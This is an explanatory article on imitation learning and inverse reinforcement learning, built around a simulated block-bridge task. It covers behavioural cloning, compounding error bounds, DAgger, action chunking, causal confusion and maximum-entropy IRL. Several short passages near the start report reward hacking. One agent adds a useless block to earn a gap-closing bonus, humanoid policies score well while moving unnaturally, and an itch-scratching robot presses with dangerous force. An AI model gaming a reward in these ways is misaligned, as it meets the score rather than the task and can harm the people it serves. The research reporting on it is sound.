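# Learning from human demonstrations: imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning and tasks that are hard to demonstrate

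## Teaching a task without writing down its reward

Learning from demonstration is a family of machine-learning methods in which a machine learns a task from a person who shows it how. Engineers have used it to make a van follow a road and a helicopter fly aerobatics. In imitation learning, the machine copies what the person did. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), it infers what the person was trying to achieve, then looks for its own way of achieving it. With either method, a programmer doesn't have to write a numerical score for good behaviour, which is harder than it sounds. But somebody has to be able to do the task, at least roughly. Judging which of two attempts is better looks easier, so researchers can ask people to do that when they doubt anyone can demonstrate the task.

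### A bridge of loose blocks

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score. A program, the agent, tries a task many times, receives a score after each step, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored highly. In *Reinforcement learning for scaffold-free construction of spanning structures*, Vallat, Wang and colleagues (2023) at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, used it to train two simulated robot arms to bridge a gap with loose blocks and no scaffolding. The simulation is a two-dimensional grid of equilateral triangles under gravity, the blocks are hexagons, and in the basic version the two supports stand one to seven triangle-widths apart. For all but the narrowest gaps, the arms have to cooperate, one holding its block steady while the other sets the next block against it. They succeed when the structure joins both supports and stands after they let go,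 held up only by friction and compression.

The *state* specifies how the blocks are currently arranged and which arm acts next. An *action* is one way of attaching a new block to the structure and holding it there. The simulator then checks whether any combination of friction and compression forces would keep everything still, so the next state is either the old structure plus one block or a collapse. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in it. The *horizon* is the number of decisions in an episode, which is a few for a narrow gap and more for a wide one.

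The *reward function* scores each state and action. Vallat and colleagues rewarded the agent for completing a stable bridge and penalised it for a collapse, or for sending both arms to the same spot. They added a further reward whenever the open distance between the two sides shrank. The agent tries to maximise the discounted total,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives with the fifth block is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The same reward with the tenth block is worth about 0.39, so of two sound bridges the one with fewer blocks scores higher. States, actions, the rule for what happens next, rewards and discount together form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such a task. In one experiment the agent practised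 for 40,000 episodes.

### Why not simply reward success?

A reward of 1 for a standing bridge and 0 for everything else would state the aim accurately but teach the agent very little. Every failed attempt would have the same total reward, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out, so the agent would have nothing to guide its search until it first succeeded by luck. A bridge that fell at the first block would score the same as one that lacked only the last. Even after a success, the agent would have to work out which of its placements contributed to it.

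Rare success may slow learning more than delayed reward does. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) solved a mathematical model in which an agent chooses a series of velocities and earns most of its reward only by ending up close to a target. When the agent starts far from the target, learning time grows exponentially with the square of that distance. It also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but not with the number of time steps. Delay only adds a later phase in which the agent straightens its path after learning to reach the target.

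Their model is simple, and the two difficulties are harder to separate in block-building, because every further placement is another chance to ruin the structure. If only one placement in four were sound at each of ten steps, random building would succeed about once in a million attempts. Vallat and colleagues did find that the harder gaps had states in which a single action led to success. Practice on narrow gaps helped their agent with the wide ones.

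The usual remedy is to reward signs of progress as well. The bridge reward, in the form that a later EPFL project took over, is a weighted sum of six *features*, measurable properties of a state or action:

- whether the agent placed a block
- whether the two sides came closer together
- whether the bridge now stands
- whether something collapsed or collided
- how many new contact surfaces the block created
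- how many opposing sides it created

Someone has to choose the six weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for the Construction of Spanning Structures*, El Amrani's report on that later project (2023–24), gives two objections to choosing them by hand. Tuning takes a long time, and maximising the tuned reward may lead an agent away from the real objective. For example, when the bonus for closing the gap had too much weight, an agent put a useless block on top of its bridge, probably because the block brought the structure nearer the far side.

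Both complaints apply beyond bridges. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) draws on correspondence with researchers about how they chose the rewards in their self-driving papers. Researchers behind eight publications described the process, and all had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Language models have since taken over much of this work. They write the reward as computer code, read the training results and revise it, and the resulting rewards typically outperform human-written ones by a wide margin. But this is still trial and error, and the second complaint still applies.

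Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh tested such systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). On tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward. All nine looked unnatural to the only two raters, who had both co-written the paper, but the researchers also wrote two policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

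### Three things a person can contribute

A person can build a few bridges and have a computer copy them. The computer records each state and the placement the person chose there, then learns a policy that chooses the same way. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe this as learning *how* an expert solves a task, and say the learner is not generally meant to outdo the expert. Their definition assumes that the demonstrators are "proficient agents".

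The same recordings can also serve as evidence of *why* the person built that way. In IRL the learner looks for a reward function under which the person's choices make sense. On the bridge task that could mean finding the six weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning then produces a policy from the inferred reward. IRL is useful because the aim often stays the same when circumstances change. If the gap widens or the blocks become more slippery, the recorded placements may no longer work, but the goal is still a standing bridge. IRL also suits tasks whose aims are familiar but hard to weigh against each other. Abbeel and Ng gave driving as their example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, since it is hard to write down exactly how a driver balances different considerations.

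The person can instead let the agent do the building and only judge the results. This is preference-based reward learning, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In El Amrani's version, a rater watches short videos of two complete attempts, one above the other, and answers "Top", "Same", "Bottom" or "Not Sure". The program fits a reward function to the answers, the agent trains on that reward, and the rater then compares its new attempts.

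Authors disagree about where imitation learning ends and IRL begins. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis count IRL as a category of imitation learning, and Adams et al. call it a form of learning from demonstration. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the two as separate and uses "imitation" only for recovering the expert's behaviour. Others use "apprenticeship learning" for the whole field. El Amrani describes both imitation learning and IRL as methods that "learn a reward from human demonstrations". That is true of IRL but not of behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, in which the learner predicts the person's action in each state without using a reward.

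The term "imitation learning" causes the least confusion when used broadly, for any method that learns a policy from demonstrations, whether or not it also infers a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward from behaviour. The two overlap when the inferred reward is used to train a policy, but not when the goal is only to understand the demonstrator.

### Where the methods came from

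Imitation learning came before inverse reinforcement learning, and an early use was driving. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes a small neural network that steered a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University using camera and laser images. That network learned from about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. Pomerleau soon replaced the pictures with a live driver in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, giving the network the current video image as input and the person's steering direction as the correct answer. After about five minutes of training on someone driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could follow the road by itself at up to 20 miles per hour.

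The computer scientist Stuart Russell first posed the inverse problem in general form in 1998. The task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and of what it senses, and a model of its surroundings. Ng and Russell published early algorithms in 2000, and Abbeel and Ng published their work on apprenticeship in 2004.

Learning from rankings and ratings also long predates its best-known success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it to modern neural networks. The raters were contractors who read a one- or two-sentence task description and then compared clips one to two seconds long. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, which was enough for agents to learn many Atari games and simulated robot tasks. About an hour of human time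 taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement with no obvious reward to write down.

### The case for comparing instead of showing

El Amrani had all three kinds of input to choose from and chose comparisons. Spelled out, the argument for that choice runs:

1. Methods that learn from demonstrations need good demonstrations.
2. An untrained person can hardly build a wide self-supporting arch in simulation.
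3. Such a person can still tell which of two attempts at the arch is better.

Therefore the machine should learn this task from comparisons.

Only premise 2 is explicit. El Amrani writes that building a wide arch can be hard for "an untrained human", especially in simulation, because it is hard to grasp how friction affects simulated blocks and to judge whether a structure is stable. "Untrained" seems to mean unpractised with the physics of the blocks, since this reason doesn't involve joysticks or experience of teaching robots. El Amrani presents the premise as an observation, and none of the experiments has a person try to build the arch.

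The reader has to supply Premise 1. The difficulty of demonstrating a task is a reason against imitation learning and IRL only if clumsy demonstrations lead to a bad policy or a wrong reward, and how much they do depends on the method. The decision to put a human rater in the loop introduces Premise 3.

Christiano and colleagues come much closer to stating premise 3. They wanted a method that non-experts could use for tasks where people can "recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". Their example of something hard to demonstrate was controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. A person who cannot coordinate those joints may still be able to see whether the robot is walking.

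The arch is a harder case, because El Amrani's untrained person lacks the judgement of friction and stability that a rater might need to compare two half-built arches. Video of complete attempts partly solves this, since anyone can see which structure fell down. It helps less when both fell, and early in El Amrani's training with a human rater, most attempts failed at the first or second block.

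## Imitation learning: copying what the demonstrator does

Behavioural cloning only has to predict the person's action in each state, so it is the simplest method for testing El Amrani's first premise, that learning from demonstrations requires good ones. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) highlights the advantage that the learner needs neither practice of its own nor knowledge of how its surroundings respond. But mistakes in copying matter more than they seem to, because the learner's own actions determine which states it faces next.

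### Behavioural cloning

The training program splits the recorded demonstrations into state-action pairs and sets some aside for testing. A neural network takes a state as input and assigns a probability to each possible action. The program computes a loss by comparing these probabilities with what the person did, then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it. It repeats this over many batches of pairs, usually until the loss on the set-aside pairs stops falling, after which the network chooses actions on its own.

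The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions,

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where N is the number of pairs and π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy with parameters θ gives to the person's action aᵢ in state sᵢ. On the bridge task, a policy that gave probability 0.9 to the placement the person chose would add about 0.1 to the sum. One that gave it 0.01 would add 4.6, so the loss punishes confident errors heavily.

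Steering angles and joint movements vary continuously, so the network outputs a probability density instead. If that density is a bell curve of fixed width centred on a single best guess, minimising the loss is the same as minimising the squared distance between the guess and the person's action.

This is ordinary supervised learning, the method used to train image classifiers. But a cloned policy's actions, unlike a classifier's answers, affect the next input it receives. If the policy steers slightly too far left, it will next receive an image of the road from that position. Researchers call the resulting mismatch between the training states and the states the policy reaches *covariate shift* or *distribution shift*.

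### How small mistakes compound

Suppose a cloned policy has a 2% chance of a mistake at each step. It would look excellent on the set-aside pairs, with 98% of its predictions correct, but it would complete a 50-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

How much that matters depends on what happens after the mistake. If each mistake spoils only one step and the learner then recovers, it can expect 50 × 0.02 = 1 bad step per attempt. But a mistake may lead to a state that no demonstration covers, where the learner has had no training. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the states it was trained on. If it never recovers, every step from the first mistake onwards is bad, and the expected number of bad steps is about 19 out of 50. Doubling the task to 100 steps roughly triples that number, to about 57.

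Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a general bound. Let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, let J be the expected total cost over a horizon of T steps, and let ε be the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states the *demonstrator* visits. Then

J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

The bound has one factor of T because a departure can happen at any of the T steps, so the chance of at least one is at most Tε. It has a second because a departure can spoil up to T steps. With ε at 0.001, the extra cost is at most 2.5 over 50 steps and 10 over 100. With ε at 0.02, the bound for 50 steps is 50, which is uninformative because the total cost can't exceed 50.

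The bound doesn't assume that the learner can recover from a mistake, so it has to cover tasks on which it never does. On some of these tasks, the extra cost does grow with the square of the horizon. On many other tasks the learner can recover, as when a car drifts a few centimetres and steers back. A bridge-builder can't undo a collapse, but building a bridge takes few decisions. With ten placements and the same 2% chance of a mistake on each, the clone finishes without a mistake 82% of the time. The length of the task is therefore less of a problem for a bridge-builder than the fact that mistakes can't be undone.

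### DAgger: asking for corrections

More demonstrations don't necessarily help. In an experiment in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a person played a racing game, driving a kart around a track floating in space, and a simple controller learned to steer from the game's images. The controller kept driving off the track, and training it on more laps made no difference. The laps were nearly all alike, so none showed how to get back from the edge.

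Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data where the learner needs it:

1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let that policy attempt the task, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

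In early rounds the demonstrator can also take over at random for some of the steps, so that a bad first policy doesn't fill the dataset with hopeless states. With one lap of data per round, the kart no longer fell off the track at all after 15 rounds. Ross and colleagues found the same pattern in a Super Mario game, where the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never included getting over one from right beside it. A policy trained only on those demonstrations sometimes got stuck against an obstacle. DAgger's policies eventually learned to get over, because they got stuck during training and the planner supplied the right action for those states.

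The corresponding bound is

J(DAgger) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the states that the *learners* visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Because training now covers the learner's own states, the error rate still applies after a mistake. Each of the T steps adds at most u × ε on average, so the added cost grows linearly with T.

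That holds only if u stays small as the task gets longer, meaning the demonstrator could correct a mistake within a few steps. The learner must also be able to imitate the demonstrator well across all the collected states at once, and the number of rounds has to grow roughly with uT. When a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the error bound again grows with the square of T. DAgger could teach a bridge-builder what to do with a lopsided structure that is still standing, but it can't help once the structure has collapsed.

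It also requires the person to give correct actions in situations they would never have got into and, in the basic version, without being in control. Frequent questions are tiring, and Zare and colleagues report that people's answers become late or inaccurate. Later variants let the person step in only when they see trouble, or let the robot decide when to ask, but neither change makes the questions easier to answer. An untrained person who struggles to plan an arch on an empty grid would have to say which block might fix a crooked arch, and that may well be harder than building one.

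### Does a long task have to be harder to copy?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the usual interpretation of these bounds is often too pessimistic about plain cloning. For more than a decade, researchers had usually taken the bounds to mean that plain cloning's error grows quadratically with the length of the task and that interactive methods avoid this.

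A simplified version of their reasoning runs as follows. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner picks from a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's own. Take a candidate that departs from the demonstrator somewhere in a fraction p of episodes. The chance that it nevertheless agrees with all n demonstrations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks fast as n grows. So any candidate that still fits after n demonstrations very probably has a p of no more than about log|Π|/n. Episodes without a departure lose nothing, and an episode with one loses at most R, the largest total reward available. The expected shortfall is therefore at most about

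R · log|Π| / n,

and the horizon has disappeared from the formula. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals T and the growth is linear, as with DAgger. Foster and colleagues also prove that questioning the demonstrator interactively can't improve on this without further assumptions.

Foster and colleagues don't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who took the error rate ε as given. A clone that keeps making mistakes at 2% of steps will still do badly on a long task. Foster and colleagues study how rare mistakes become as the number of demonstrations grows, and a longer demonstration also gives more evidence about the demonstrator's rule. This requires the policy to use one rule for the whole task. If it has a separate rule for each time step, log|Π| itself grows with T, and the quadratic penalty returns. The penalty can also return when rewards arrive at every step and the demonstrator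 acts partly at random, as people tend to. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, though, where the demonstrators were trained policies rather than people, the clones' shortfall did not grow with the horizon once the rewards were put on a common scale.

The argument depends on matching the demonstrator exactly, which is possible with a limited list of actions but not when the action is a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner estimates a smooth curve from n exact points. Its average distance from the curve can fall to about 1/n, yet its chance of hitting the curve exactly at a new point is zero. A clone with continuous actions is therefore always slightly off, and its success depends on whether these small errors die out.

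Small training errors can lead to large errors in use, even on tasks that look easy. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks in which disturbances fade by themselves and the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably. Any learner that returns a similarly simple policy will, on at least one of these tasks, have an error in use at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. That factor is about 11 at 50 steps and 17,000 at 200.

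A one-dimensional version of their example gives the idea. Let x be the distance from where the demonstrator would be, and let it change by

xₜ₊₁ = ±1.1 xₜ + uₜ,

where uₜ is the learner's action. The sign is fixed but unknown, and the demonstrations don't reveal it because the demonstrator stays at x = 0. Near zero, a smooth policy acts roughly like uₜ = kxₜ for some number k. Each step then multiplies the error by k + 1.1 or by k − 1.1, depending on the sign. Whatever k is, one of these has a size of at least 1.1, and at that rate an error of 1 millimetre becomes 117 millimetres after 50 steps. This toy system is unstable to begin with. The full construction uses systems that would settle down if the learner did nothing, and the attempt to imitate the demonstrator is what makes one of them unstable.

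A policy is "simple" here if it is smooth, has no memory, and adds either no random noise or the same kind in every state. More complicated policies can avoid this problem. But if the system is unstable without control, then on some tasks no method can avoid exponential error growth using the demonstrator's trajectories alone. That includes inverse reinforcement learning, unless the learner can also practise. Plain cloning does work when the demonstrator reliably corrects disturbances and the demonstrated states are spread widely enough. Its error in use then exceeds its training error by a factor that grows only linearly with the horizon.

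These results are consistent because the effect of the horizon depends on whether exact copying is possible and, if it isn't, whether small errors shrink. The horizon matters little when there is a limited list of actions, the same rule applies throughout and the demonstrator is consistent. With continuous actions, it matters little if the learned policy and its surroundings together damp errors, but a great deal if they amplify them. The walking robot of Foster and colleagues had continuous actions and showed no penalty, so the exponential result describes a risk rather than the normal case. Dividing a continuous action into small bins doesn't automatically remove this risk, because the rounding errors can grow too. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, a 2026 analysis of such binning, finds that the error in use stays comparable to the training error if the rounded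 policy is smooth in a suitable sense, but that some learned ways of dividing up actions don't meet this condition.

El Amrani's bridge-builder chooses from a list of placements, so it is closer to the favourable case. It would fall under the unfavourable case if a person had to guide the robot arms by joystick.

### Action chunking and diffusion policies

Robot engineers found ways to make cloning work before theorists could explain why they worked. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts the next k actions from a single observation, then carries out some or all of them before looking again. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that almost all leading robot policies use it, including the large general-purpose ones. In their tests on 90 simulated manipulation tasks, with 50 human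 demonstrations each, action chunking raised the average success rate from 69% to 89%. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, it raised the success rate from 28% to 75%.

A robot can do better by looking less often and carrying out a fixed sequence of actions, called a chunk, between looks. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, offer an explanation based on stability. During a chunk, the robot's errors can't influence its next decisions. If the system damps disturbances by itself, the errors fade before the robot looks again. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under this condition, fairly short chunks keep the total error from growing with the horizon. Robot arms often damp disturbances in this way because a low-level controller keeps pulling the hand towards its commanded position.

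For systems that don't, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the person's commands as the machine carries them out, but recording the original commands. The data then include how the person responds when slightly off course. Some demonstrations have no added noise. The method collects examples of recovery in a single session, while DAgger needs repeated rounds, but the person has to work with unreliable controls.

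Stability can't be the whole explanation. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small action errors on twelve manipulation tasks and measured how they evolved. Few states clearly damped the errors, and many amplified them. Lazzati and colleagues also built policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. These policies succeeded 94% of the time on the 90 tasks, more often than chunking, although they made as many decisions as an ordinary policy. Older observations help partly because they predate the latest errors.

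Action chunks also help because people can act differently in the same situation. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators paused for several steps at the handle before pulling. A policy that receives only the current observation has no record of how long it has waited, so it assigns some probability to waiting and the rest to moving. A policy can reproduce the pause if it commits to a sequence of actions or if its input includes observations from before the pause began. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, another 2026 study, likewise finds that such habits affect the best chunk length more than compounding error does, except when demonstrations are few (100 in its smallest dataset). Neither explanation covers the tool-hanging task, where delayed observations reached only 52%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an averaging effect, since a chunked policy learns to predict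 each action from many different moments.

*Diffusion policies* start from random numbers and refine them over several passes into an action or a whole chunk. They learn to do this from demonstrated actions with noise added. In principle they can represent several quite different good actions in the same state, which is the usual argument for them, but their benefit in practice may have another source. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared policies on 28 benchmarks and attribute the benefit mainly to combining noise in training with step-by-step refinement. Lazzati and colleagues saw little sign of multiple strategies in the diffusion policies they trained. On the hard artificial system of Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy still drifted much less than a plain clone, and chunking improved it further.

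### Two faults that more data may not cure

Both faults can survive a large dataset and a low training loss.

One problem is averaging. Suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead, and half the demonstrators pass it on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). A network trained to minimise squared error will output the action a that minimises ½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)². This equals a² + 1, so the network outputs a = 0 and steers straight into the obstacle. More demonstrations with the same split would not fix this, because their average would still be zero.

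The solution is a policy that can give high probability to left and right and low probability to the middle, such as a diffusion policy. Zare and colleagues describe an alternative in which the network scores each combination of state and action and the robot takes the best-scoring action. This allows sharp switches between behaviours but requires more computation. Block-building is less affected by the problem, because a network that chooses from a list can give two good opening moves a probability of one half each, and after the first block the structure shows which plan is under way.

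The other fault is *causal confusion*, in which the learner relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of what prompts it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. When that network drives, it doesn't brake, because the light comes on only after braking starts. With the dashboard hidden, an identical network has to base its braking on the pedestrian in the road, and it drives well.

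The previous action often misleads a policy in the same way as the light, because people tend to keep doing what they were just doing. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang et al., who trained one policy with the car's recent path as an input and one without. The policy given the path predicted held-out human actions better. When driving, however, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect by printing the last action in a corner of Atari screens. In Pong, the network given the printed action had a lower validation loss but played worse.

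Some of their confused policies caught up when given many more demonstrations, but others never did. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a case from 2026 in which more data could not help, because part of the network could fit its training target exactly by copying one of its own inputs. When a sign that accompanies the true cause predicts just as well, the demonstrations give no reason to prefer the cause.

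To find the cause, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then test which subset to trust. They either ask the expert about states where versions using different subsets disagree, or let those versions act and compare their rewards. Both tests need more than the recordings that plain cloning uses. Other fixes target a particular symptom. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), for instance, proposes a method that deals only with reliance on the previous action and needs no access to the environment during training. No solution since then has been both general and easy to apply. Researchers disagree about whether the problem is separate from covariate shift. DAgger helps with both but needs an expert available during training.

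### What cloning needs from a demonstrator

Cloning needs demonstrations that cover the states the learner will meet. For the arch, these should include different gap widths and partial structures, because a policy trained only on the first steps of building narrow bridges has no examples to draw on midway through a wide one. It also helps if the demonstrator does the same thing in the same situation. Unexplained pauses and changes of plan make the demonstrator's actions harder to predict, and the learner has no way to distinguish the ones that matter.

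Demonstrations of recovery are harder to get, and a demonstrator's skill can be a drawback. The kart driver's clean laps and the planner's well-timed jumps were poor training examples because they didn't include the mistakes that the clones would make. An untrained builder would produce plenty of crooked structures, but these are useful only if the same person then fixes them, which takes more skill than building them straight.

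The case for premise 1 is strongest on competence. Foster and colleagues measure their clone against the demonstrator, who may be unskilled, so a perfect result under their theory means only that the clone copies the demonstrator faithfully. If a person's arches stand one time in four, a perfect clone's will too. A clone may do slightly better when the person's slips are random, because it can always choose the action the person took most often. But it can't correct a consistent misjudgement, such as trusting friction to hold a joint that always slides, because the loss rewards the network for predicting the person's placement whether or not the bridge then stood.

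## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring the goal behind the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can help a learner avoid repeating a person's consistent mistakes. A learner that has inferred the person's reward can, in principle, pursue it more skilfully than the person did. This would weaken El Amrani's first premise, that learning from demonstrations requires good ones. In practice, some IRL methods only match the demonstrator's performance, and some never produce a reusable reward.

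### The problem and the case for it

In IRL, the programmer supplies everything in the Markov decision process except the reward. The computer also receives the demonstrator's policy or, more realistically, some recorded trajectories. It has to find a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal.

The usual argument for inferring the reward goes back to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their claim that the reward, rather than the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the ...". On the bridge task, a policy has to give a placement for every arrangement of blocks, while the reward is six weights, which may still apply when the gap widens. Abbeel and Ng use almost the same words and describe the idea as a presupposition on which reinforcement learning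 is founded. The idea still needs testing, because a reward inferred in one set of circumstances may not carry over to another.

Ng and Russell first worked out which rewards are consistent with a given policy. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a list with one number per state. Let P* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the demonstrator chooses the action, and let Pₐ be the same table for some other action a. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every such a and in every state,

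(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the *value* of each state, meaning the discounted total reward the demonstrator can expect from there on. The inequality therefore requires the demonstrated action to lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any alternative would. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the inequality in a few lines from the definition of an optimal policy. The reward for the current state cancels because it is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes.

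Suppose that one placement completes the bridge, another makes it collapse, and the demonstrator chooses the one that completes it. The condition then requires a standing bridge to be worth at least as much as a collapse. Values of 10 and 0 satisfy it, but so do 0 and 0, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell look for the reward that maximises

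Σₛ [Q(s, a*) − max Q(s, a)] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

with a limit on how large any reward can be. Here a* is the demonstrated action, the maximum is over the other actions, and Q(s, a) is the discounted total from taking action a in state s and following the demonstrator afterwards. The first sum favours rewards under which the next-best action is clearly worse. The penalty, whose strength is λ, favours rewards that are zero in most states. A standard technique, linear programming, solves the problem efficiently.

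These preferences are heuristics, and the person's real reward may not have either property. The optimality condition also assumes that the person never makes mistakes. If a builder's placement from the same state sometimes completes a bridge and sometimes knocks it down, the condition treats both placements as optimal, so the standing bridge and the collapse must have the same value. Later methods deal with imperfect behaviour in different ways.

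### Matching features instead of recovering the reward

Abbeel and Ng pursued a more modest aim. They looked for a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator's on the demonstrator's own reward, even if that reward stays unknown. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists the weights. The *feature expectations* of a policy π are the discounted totals it can expect of each feature,

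μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The expected total reward is then w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations differ by a distance of at most ε, and the list of weights has length at most 1, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(demonstrator)‖ ≤ ε.

Their algorithm closes that distance in rounds:

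1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

At the end, either an engineer inspects the collected policies and picks one, or the program picks one at random at the start of each attempt. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds and calculated how many demonstrations are enough. With six features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed shortfall of 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total), their formula gives about 6,600 demonstrations for 95% confidence.

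That figure covers the worst case. In a highway simulator, Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute demonstration for each of five driving styles, some of them deliberately dangerous, and judged that the learner reproduced all five. The algorithm inferred a weight of −0.08 on colliding from a driver who avoided collisions, and +0.23 from one who hit as many cars as possible. For a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, the weight on colliding was only 0.01, against 0.81 for being in the middle lane. These weights look sensible, but the theory guarantees only that the policy performs about as well as the demonstrator.

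Feature matching also reproduces the demonstrator's failures. If a builder's bridges stand nine times in ten, a policy that matches all the builder's features will fail one time in ten. Feature matching avoids copying individual placements, which helps when several placements work equally well, but it doesn't distinguish what the builder wanted from what the builder achieved.

### Maximum entropy: turning frequencies into weights

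Matching features can also leave the behaviour itself undecided. Suppose a skilled builder makes ten attempts at a narrow gap, with the following results.

| Build | Completed | Blocks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short bridge | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| B: longer bridge | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| C: collapse | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The builder averages 0.9 completed bridges and 3.2 blocks per attempt. The builder never made a four-block bridge, but if one were also possible, a learner could match both averages by building A five times, the four-block bridge four times and C once.

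In Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the solution is to choose, from all the probability distributions that match the features, the one with the greatest *entropy*. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages. When actions have predictable results, the chosen distribution always has the form

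P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w),

where f(τ) is the list of feature totals for trajectory τ and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The formula is a demonstrator model, an assumption about how a person's reward produces their actions. It allows for mistakes, but expects costly ones to be rare.

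With only the three builds in the table, the weights follow from the logarithms of the ratios between their probabilities, because Z(w) cancels. A and B differ only by two blocks:

ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.253 = (3 − 5) × w_blocks, so w_blocks = −0.63.

A and C differ by one completion and two blocks:

ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.946 = w_completed + 2 × w_blocks, so w_completed = 1.946 + 1.253 = +3.20.

The fitted reward is therefore +3.20 for completing the bridge and −0.63 for each block. A scores 1.32, B scores 0.07 and C scores −0.63, and the formula turns these scores back into probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Because the builder chose A more often than B, the program inferred that the builder wanted short bridges.

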